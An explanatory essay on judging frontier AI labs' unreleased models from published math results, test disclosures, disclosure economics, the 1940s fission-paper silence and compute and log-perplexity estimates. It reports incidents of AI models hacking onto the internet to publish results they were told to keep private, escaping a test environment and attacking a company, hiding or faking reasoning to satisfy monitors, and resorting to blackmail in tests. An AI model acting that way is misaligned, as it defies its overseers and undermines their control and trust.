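OpenAI attributed most of the October manuscripts to a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If that is right, the model needed much less human direction than the Navier–Stokes agents did. But OpenAI withheld the prompts, which could have ranged from a bare statement of the problem to several useful hints. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the mathematicians' panel had asked labs to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result.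 OpenAI gave only estimates of the computing power and did not name the model.

Alpöge has written that he chose the general setting for the Riemann work and Claude supplied the step he expected to surprise mathematicians most. He is an expert who had been planning for the problem since he was a student, so someone with less training might have got much less from the same model. In August, after an unreleased Claude had improved a related result, Anthropic did not expect the methods involved to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

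A correct solution also isn't necessarily new. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, OpenAI's researchers then deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. Bloom could correct them because he knew the problems and could look up the papers.

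The dispute over Navier–Stokes is harder for outsiders to settle, because mathematicians can compare the published proofs but only OpenAI can examine its training data. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the route that he and Alpöge had been following with the help of Codex and Claude. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before it became public and said the proofs differed significantly. It could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

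Readers also can't tell from a proof how the model behaves in other work. OpenAI took the model behind the May 2026 result out of internal use because of safety incidents, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Staff had told the model to keep some benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened and two months after celebrating the mathematical result. By then it had improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use.

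### Tests with published failures

Labs could let outsiders calculate a success rate by running their models on a fixed list of problems and reporting every outcome. Epoch AI makes this argument in *About FrontierMath*, which explains its collection of open research problems. Its staff regard the best AI results so far as proof that such achievements are possible, but find it hard to judge how common such achievements are. With a fixed list, outsiders would know how many problems the models had tried.

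In September 2026 Epoch AI applied the idea to Erdős problems in a test called FrontierMath Erdős. It published all 68 problems, the spending limit, and both the failures and the successes. A model that solved ten problems would have a success rate of about 15% within a known budget, whereas nobody could calculate a rate for the ten results from Astra. The list is fairly short, so one extra solution changes the score by about 1.5 percentage points. The rate also may not hold for other kinds of mathematics.

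Outsiders can also set such a test for an unreleased model. First Proof is a challenge in which leading mathematicians set research problems for AI systems. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions*. Feedback from experts suggested that at least five were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. Readers therefore learned that the model had probably solved around half the problems and that OpenAI's confidence in a proof could be misplaced.

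The setup still left doubt about human help. OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked the model to refine an argument, and they used ChatGPT to check and format the proofs. Scientific American later wrote that the companies' opaque internal efforts had done far better than their public models in that round. The difference probably came partly from better models and partly from extra computing power or assistance. For instance, members of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that giving their model hours to think had brought surprising gains.

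### Claude Mythos Preview

Labs sometimes publish test results and a system card for a model that most people cannot use. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone could read the system card, but only people with access granted by Anthropic could check the published results by testing the model.

AISI, the British government's testing body, ran its own tests on the model. Unlike the findings in the system card, AISI's public findings came from people with no commercial interest in the model. Readers still had to trust the testers, because few other groups could run comparable tests.

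Anthropic later used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages. The company spent $100,000 on tokens, and Willison could quote from its prompts, including an instruction to look for difficult findings rather than "low hanging fruit". Other specialists can check a weakness once they know the details, just as they can check a proof. In this case they also knew the token cost and part of the instructions, but they could not repeat the search without access to Mythos Preview.

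### The Axios report of November 2026

Outsiders know least about a model when the lab publishes neither results nor a system card. On 24 November, the news outlet Axios reported on such models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than any the companies had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

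Public statements support parts of this account independently of the unnamed sources. OpenAI had written in September that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best released model at the time. Anthropic had acknowledged an unreleased research version of Claude in August. OpenAI had disclosed that internal models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as their developers intend, had written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

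The more alarming details come only from the sources, who told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors, and that some models were difficult or impossible to control in tests. The earlier incidents make these claims plausible, but outsiders have no test results to check them against. The sources' description of the models as "far more powerful" is also vague without a score or a list of tasks.

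Two dozen sources are much better than one, especially if they gave similar accounts independently. But they may all have spoken to Mills because they were worried, and some worked outside the two companies, so we can't tell from their number how many employees share their fears. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios named none of the employees who feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

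An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold its work despite the expense. It had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has much stronger models, and neither offers any measure of them.

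A gap between internal and public models is normal. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in a 2025 post, which Willison reproduced, that people at a leading lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. Some of Mills's sources would make the gap permanent. As Business Today described the idea, labs would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the models' full capabilities. Outsiders would see more of what the best models produce, but they still couldn't choose their own tests and count the failures.

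## Why do labs withhold research, and what can be inferred from silence?

Labs usually say they withhold research because competitors could copy it or because someone could use it to do harm. Anthropic has also said that some findings would help the whole industry move faster than is safe. Former employees and outside critics suspect that labs also hold back results that make them look bad. The motive affects what outsiders should conclude when a lab publishes nothing, because a lab is probably weaker than it looks if it hides only its failures, and stronger if it hides its most dangerous successes.

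### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Rivals can copy a published method without paying for the experiments that led to it, so a lab that publishes gives up part of its lead. OpenAI cited only the risk of misuse when it withheld parts of its GPT-2 work, but it also cited competition when it withheld details of GPT-4. The risk of misuse matters most for findings an attacker could use directly, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

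On 5 November 2026, Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work and oversees its published safety policy, defended the company's redactions to METR's report on both commercial and safety grounds. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them also risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

McCandlish's safety argument starts from METR's own worry that AI systems which help build their successors could make progress faster and faster. He argued that if other labs learned what was driving Anthropic's speed-up, they could copy it, leaving everyone less time to make the resulting models safe. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

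The argument that publishing would help rivals depends on whether they already know the methods. If OpenAI and Google use similar ones, publication would speed them up very little, and withholding the methods would deprive the public of evidence with almost no benefit. Outsiders can't judge this because they would need to see both the redacted passages and what the other labs know.

The redactions also slow down only Anthropic's competitors, since Anthropic can keep using the methods it withheld. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and keeping the methods from other labs is consistent with that. But a company would have removed these passages whether it sincerely wanted slower progress or only wanted to stay ahead.

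### Unfavourable results

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave METR a rare chance to compare what a lab published with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

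The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

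The private caveat describes no method, so a rival or an attacker would gain little from reading it. Anthropic may have made the public wording firmer because it wished to appear safely below the threshold. Ordinary editing could also explain the difference, since the published sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and people often drop caveats when they summarise. One sentence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but several such differences, all favouring the company, would be much harder to explain as editing.

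### Safety research

Labs have a commercial reason to keep safety research private, even though other labs could use it to make their own models safer. Businesses want AI agents that follow instructions and don't waste or misuse their computers, so a technique for making agents behave this way can attract customers. Similarly, Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars kept crash data private partly because they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

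Publishing a safety problem can also bring bad press. Anthropic released tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail, and many news articles then criticized Claude. Another lab with similar findings might decide not to publish them.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Most of it probably went unpublished because papers take time to write and many results are too small to be worth the effort, rather than because the company decided to hide it.

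Safety research is also hard to separate from other research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models behave as intended. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer. The technique then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A lab that promises to publish its safety research but withhold its capabilities research would have to decide how to classify such a technique, and it has a commercial interest in the decision.

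When a lab withholds research, whatever its reason, outside researchers may spend months repeating the work, and other labs may release models without a safeguard that already exists.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

A lab can have several motives for withholding research, and its lawyers' motives may differ from its scientists'. Still, some evidence fits one motive better than another.

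Outsiders can get evidence of a lab's motives from who has seen the withheld material. A company that fears its rivals can still show its secrets to a non-competitor, and Anthropic showed METR a great deal. That counts against the idea that it mainly wanted to hide bad results. In a small number of cases, however, Anthropic kept relevant information even from METR because it considered the material too sensitive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report. If Anthropic were willing to share the report with a committee in confidence, that would support McCandlish's explanation. A refusal would be harder to reconcile with his explanation, although Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak.

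How long a lab withholds research also helps show why. A commercial secret loses its value once rivals have found the same thing, so competition can't explain keeping it secret for years afterwards. But instructions for making a virus more dangerous could remain hazardous for decades.

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether the results a lab withholds are mostly good or mostly bad for it. A lab that is only protecting its methods should hold back flattering and unflattering findings alike. If good results come out within days and bad ones take months, the lab is probably protecting its image. But to notice this pattern, someone has to see all the results, including the unpublished ones, or the lab has to announce its tests before it knows the results.

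A decision that costs a lab money is better evidence of its motives than a statement. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes how Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing such decisions, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering out biological information very aggressively. Amodei pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi agreed that the decisions had been expensive and did not think any of them was a nefarious scheme. Anthropic's redactions are weaker evidence of good intentions because they also protect its lead.

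Finally, a lab can agree in advance on what it may remove. For the November report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported narrower terms for a separate arrangement, announced in October 2026, under which six METR employees work inside the company. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. The reported grounds don't include avoiding embarrassment, so if Anthropic kept to these terms, readers of a future report could rule out some motives for its redactions.

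### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a company knows what it is worth and investors don't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that, under certain conditions, almost every company will disclose what it knows. Their reasoning also applies to labs.

Suppose each lab's best model has a quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Each lab can prove its model's quality without giving anything up, and wants outsiders to think as highly of the model as possible. Outsiders assume that a silent lab's model has the average quality of all silent labs' models.

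Suppose labs' capabilities are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. If every lab were silent, outsiders would assume each was at the average, 50. Labs above 50 would then disclose to be rated higher. The remaining labs would average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The average would fall to 12.5, and so on, until every lab above 0 had a reason to disclose. Economists call this *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students who choose whether to reveal their grades. Once the best students have revealed theirs, the next best look worse if they keep quiet.

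*Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* (Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter) lists the main conditions for unravelling: outsiders must know that the company has the information, the company must be able to communicate it credibly and at no cost, and both sides must interpret it in the same way. These conditions rarely all hold for AI labs.

### When disclosure has a cost

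Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some companies will stay silent if disclosure costs them money, for example by requiring an audit or, more relevantly for AI labs, by giving competitors an advantage.

Suppose that disclosure costs every lab 20 points. Call the cut-off *T*. A lab exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so its quality minus the cost must equal the average of the silent labs:

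*T* − 20 = average quality of labs below *T*

Because every value is equally likely, the average value of the silent labs is *T*/2. The equation becomes *T* − 20 = *T*/2, so *T* is 40. Labs below 40 stay silent, and outsiders correctly estimate their average value at 20. A lab at 50 discloses because it keeps 30 after the cost, which is more than the 20 outsiders would assume if it stayed silent. A lab at 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent.

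Silence is still bad news in this example, but less so than when disclosure is free. If the cost of disclosure rose to 50 or more, no lab would gain by disclosing, and outsiders could infer nothing from silence.

How much a lab loses by disclosing research also depends on what it reveals. Smith distinguishes good news that leads rivals to scale back, which benefits the company announcing it, from good news that rivals can use to expand, which hurts the company. This may be why labs announce impressive results, which attract customers and investors, but withhold the methods, which would help competitors. Even so, an impressive result gives rivals some useful information by showing them that something is possible.

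### When there may be nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye described another obstacle in 1985. Sometimes outsiders don't know whether a company has any information to disclose, and a company without any can't prove it. Companies with bad news can then stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them apart from companies with no news.

Suppose that disclosure is free but a quarter of labs haven't yet tested their models. The untested labs have an average quality of 50, and labs that have tested their models stay silent if they score below about 33. The two groups of silent labs are then the same size, with averages of 50 and about 17. Outsiders can't tell the groups apart, so they credit every silent lab with about 33, which is more than the labs hiding bad results would get by disclosing them.

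METR's agreement with Anthropic dealt with part of this problem. METR said it could tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that undisclosed evidence existed, but they couldn't tell exactly what it meant, and METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

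### When the strongest labs are silent too

In Verrecchia's and Dye's models, the companies that withhold results are always those with the worst ones. Dangerous research can reverse this. Suppose again that disclosure loses a lab 20 points, but labs above 80 also stay silent because their results are hazardous.

The silent labs now include those below the cut-off *T*, with an average of *T*/2, and those between 80 and 100, with an average of 90. Their combined average is

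(*T* × *T*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*T* + 20)

At the cut-off, this must again equal *T* − 20. Solving gives *T*² = 4,400, so the cut-off is about 66 and the average of the silent labs is about 46. Outsiders would have guessed 50 with no information, so they learn very little from silence.

| Assumptions | Labs that stay silent | Average of the silent labs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | None above 0 | 0 |
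| Disclosure costs 20 | Below 40 | 20 |
| Disclosure is free, but a quarter of labs have no result | That quarter, and labs with a result below 33 | 33 |
| Disclosure is free, but labs above 80 have hazardous results | Below 43 and above 80 | 43 |
| Disclosure costs 20, and labs above 80 have hazardous results | Below 66 and above 80 | 46 |

When the strongest labs withhold research, the weakest ones look better. If disclosure hurts a lab as much as a 20-point drop in its perceived quality, outsiders will rate a silent lab with a true quality of 10 at 20 when only weak labs are silent, but at 46 when the strongest are silent too. Middling labs then also have less reason to disclose, and only those between 66 and 80, 14% of all labs, still do.

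The average also doesn't show how many silent labs are highly capable, which matters most to anyone worried about danger. About 23% of silent labs are above 80, compared with 20% of all labs. A regulator who assumed every silent lab was at 46 would overrate most of them and badly underrate the most capable.

Alfred Wagenhofer reached a similar result in 1990 for companies whose good news could prompt someone else to act against them. Smith reports that in some of Wagenhofer's cases, companies disclose only moderate values. A lab with hazardous results may stay silent to protect other people rather than itself, but outsiders see the same silence in both cases.

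### What changes if the assumptions fail

The example assumes that labs above 80 stay silent even though they would get more credit by disclosing. A lab at 90 would lose 20 points by disclosing and keep 70, but outsiders credit it with only 46 if it stays silent. If such labs disclosed, the cut-off would fall back to 40 and silence would again count against a lab. Outsiders also have to know that some results are hazardous. Otherwise, a lab could get more credit than it deserves merely by claiming to have dangerous results.

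Outsiders may be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. If disclosure cost 20 and outsiders always rated silent labs at 50, labs below 70 would stay silent, whereas only those below 40 would if outsiders drew the right conclusion from silence. Outsiders who are too trusting would therefore get less information.

Labs can also mislead. In the models, anything a company discloses is true, perhaps because an auditor checks it or investors can sue. A mathematical proof comes close to meeting this assumption, but a remark on social media doesn't, and securities law constrains only some of what a lab says about itself. If labs can exaggerate freely, outsiders should discount their claims as well as their omissions.

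Labs may not want to look as capable as possible. Investors are likely to welcome faster progress at Anthropic, but a regulator may see it as a reason to intervene. A lab near one of its own safety thresholds might prefer outsiders to underestimate it, in which case silence about how fast it is progressing could mean that progress is fast. Outsiders would need to know which audience the lab cared about most before drawing any conclusion from its silence.

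Companies also disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for honesty, or may fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. Anthropic, for example, released an unfavourable result when it published the blackmail tests, whatever its reasons.

### The missing fission papers

Outsiders have occasionally learned something important from silence. In early 1939, physicists announced that a uranium nucleus could split and release a large amount of energy. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, it was "common knowledge" that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer.

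The physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep further results on fission secret because he was worried about a weapon. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission, but the group went on publishing. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, contrasts the secrecy Szilard wanted with the older habit of holding back a result until it was ready, so that nobody could use a hint to reach the next one first.

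A post by karvind, *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, quotes a Physical Review Focus article about secrecy at the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. In 1940, the journal's editors agreed to withhold reports of significant advances because people feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. The journal did not publish the discovery of plutonium until several months after the United States had dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

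In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the same journal that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. JF Ptak Science Books notes that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of physicists, yet it dropped out of public view.

By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Soviet armed forces. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental weapon. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

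### Why Flyorov was right

Flyorov knew that physicists in several countries had been publishing on fission before the papers stopped. One missing article would have meant little, but physicists working independently were unlikely to have all lost interest in such an important subject at the same time. As a specialist, he also knew which questions they would naturally have investigated next.

He already had good reason to think that a bomb was possible. In February 1941 another Soviet physicist, V.A. Maslov, had written to the defence commissar that recent research, most of it from abroad, pointed to a chain reaction in uranium (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Soviet experts disagreed about how soon anyone could use it, and two months later the Radium Institute (1941) called practical use a more or less distant prospect. The missing papers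 suggested that Western governments took the idea more seriously than the Institute did.

The evidence was weaker than the story suggests, though, because the war had drawn many physicists into other secret work, such as radar, which would also have reduced the number of papers. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open. American scientific bodies had also announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications, so the existence of secret research was publicly known, but Flyorov had to work out that it included fission.

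Flyorov also couldn't tell from the missing papers how far any country had got. He pointed to the silence in Germany, Britain and the United States, and all three did have secret uranium projects. But nobody had achieved a chain reaction by April 1942, and papers had stopped appearing both in the United States, which had a bomb three years later, and in Germany, which never came close to building one.

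The Soviet government didn't have to rely on Flyorov's inference. It recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes the extraordinary detail in the spies' documents, which no reader could have worked out from journals.

### How AI labs differ

Flyorov wanted to know whether a secret project existed. It is public knowledge that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building more capable AI systems, so outsiders want to know how capable the systems are and how quickly they are improving. Flyorov's method was a poor way to estimate either.

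Silence from AI labs is also harder to interpret because outsiders have no recent period of openness to compare it with. The fission papers vanished within a fairly short time, but the leading labs have withheld most of their important methods for years. When a lab doesn't publish a method now, outsiders can't tell whether it has made a breakthrough, failed, or followed its usual policy.

Labs also choose what to announce. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results but withheld the model that produced them, so even a lab that publishes a lot may not disclose what outsiders most want to know. The bomb projects made no comparable announcements in the journals Flyorov read that could have distracted him from what was missing.

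A narrower version of his inference might still work. If researchers at several labs had regularly published on one subject and all stopped within a few months, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it had become valuable or dangerous. If a lab had reported results on the same benchmark for five models in a row and then left it out for the sixth, the omission would be more informative than the lab's general secrecy. Outsiders would first have to rule out an innocent explanation, since labs often drop a benchmark because their models have become too good for it.

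## How much of a closed model's training can outsiders work out?

Training a frontier model takes many chips and usually months of work. Details of the chips and the training time sometimes leak, which lets analysts estimate the training compute even if the lab has withheld it. But the estimate reveals less about a model's capabilities than it once did, because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. A pretrained model's error in predicting new text reflects those improvements, but OpenAI kept its figures for that error private until November 2026.

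### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method needs a model's size and the amount of text it read:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This rule gave about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, but OpenAI withheld both the parameter count and the number of training tokens for GPT-4.

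Even a leaked parameter count can mislead outsiders, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula for training compute. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, anyone who knows only the total will overestimate the compute tenfold.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

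Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

GPT-4 is the best-known example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second with the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use for training. If utilisation was about 33% and the run lasted 95 days, of 86,400 seconds each, the estimate is

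25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That matches Epoch AI's figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ and is roughly 70 times the compute for GPT-3. But outside estimates for GPT-4 depend heavily on the same leak, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an input that is 20% too high makes the result 20% too high. The table shows how the estimate changes with other plausible inputs.

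| Assumption | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 25,000 chips, 33% utilisation, 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 30,000 chips | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 25% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% utilisation | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| All three inputs at their lowest | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| All three inputs at their highest | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Utilisation matters most here, and outsiders cannot observe it, while the length of the run hardly matters. Peak speed is public, but it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers, and an analyst who assumes the wrong format can easily be out by a factor of two. Still, the highest and lowest figures in the table differ only threefold, a small error when successive GPT models differed by a factor of about 100.

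Outsiders can't work out a model's design from its training compute alone. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations could mean 1 trillion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, or 350 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and most post-training.

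### What a lab's chips rule out

Outsiders can sometimes work out what a lab could not have done. If GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. By another estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users, which would leave the equivalent of 280,000 chips for everything else.

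By You's estimate, the H100, the main chip in use then, was about three times as good as the A100. At that rate, 280,000 H100s running for as long as GPT-4's chips would provide about 34 times GPT-4's compute, or 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would have missed 10²⁷ even if it had stopped all its experiments. It could have trained for longer, but in You's view, tying up about half the company's chips for three months would already be "pretty irresponsible".

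Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Ranking the two by compute would have put GPT-4.5 ahead, yet many people found it disappointing. You believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

### Efficiency gains

The same amount of compute also achieves more than it used to. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a given amount of compute became about 2.8 times as effective each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

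The uncertainty grows quickly over time. If a lab used the same compute as GPT-4 to train a model three years later, the central estimate implies that the new model would match one that would have needed 23 times as much compute when GPT-4 was trained. The low estimate implies six times as much, and the high estimate implies nearly 150 times. An outsider could know the exact compute of both runs and still have little idea how much better the second model was.

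Labs withhold most of the methods behind these gains. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the public version of METR's review could not include Anthropic's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Outsiders would need such an assessment to estimate Anthropic's capabilities from an estimate of its compute.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a well-founded compute estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026. In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-6, Epoch AI's researchers forecast that it would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

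OpenAI has disclosed that it began training a more recent model, the one behind its Navier–Stokes proof, 11 days before publishing the proof. At the utilisation assumed for GPT-4, 100,000 H100s would deliver about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and a million would deliver about 3 × 10²⁶. Without a chip count, the dates therefore leave at least a tenfold range for the training compute, and they don't show how much the model built on earlier training.

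### How log-perplexity works

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures for log-perplexity, which reflects both compute and efficiency. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company had long used it as its main measure of progress in pretraining.

A pretrained model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. They do this for all *n* tokens in a test text and average the natural logarithms:

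log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the result zero or more, and lower is better.

For example, a model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10% has errors of 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Its log-perplexity is their average, 1.07. The third token accounts for more than two-thirds of the total because the error is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability.

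*Perplexity* is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power of the log-perplexity. As HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) illustrates, a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's figures run from 0.99 downwards, so they can only be log-perplexities. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls them perplexity scores, which could lead readers to think that the models had done better than perfect.

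OpenAI calls a pretrained model a compressor because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A computer can store a token in fewer bits (ones and zeros) if a model predicted it well, so a better predictor can compress the same text into a smaller file.

The test text must be new to the model, because a model can predict text it has memorised without understanding it. OpenAI used part of its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot, so the test was the same for every model. Pachocki chose code because it gave "the numbers we rely on most today". He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they had been trained on a different kind of text, and their ability to predict code would have been a poor guide to their general abilities.

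### The published figures

The essay gives three exact or nearly exact points and a range that Pachocki expects to matter next. The other columns of the table convert them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The third column gives the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
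|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | 2.0 | Unknown |

Such a large change in ability can raise the figure only from 37% to 47% because much of any computer program, such as the bracket that closes an expression, is easy for even weak models to predict. Improvement has to come mainly from the harder parts, where the next token may depend on what the whole program is for.

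Pachocki also mentions advanced cybersecurity abilities, which appeared once the figure fell below 0.8. He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, said more forcefully that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. The figures therefore let outsiders compare OpenAI's pretrained models with each other, but not predict what the next one will be able to do.

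### Almost three flat years and a steep fall

OpenAI's chart included many models that the essay doesn't discuss. According to thezvi, it showed little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Log-perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2 and further for the next internal model.

The flat stretch is surprising because OpenAI's models improved greatly during it, as the July 2025 olympiad result showed. thezvi concluded that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

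Log-perplexity fell much more in 2026 than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It dropped by 0.08 between those two models, while the mathematics model was 0.15 below GPT-4. If GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4, nearly all of that 0.15 came within about a year.

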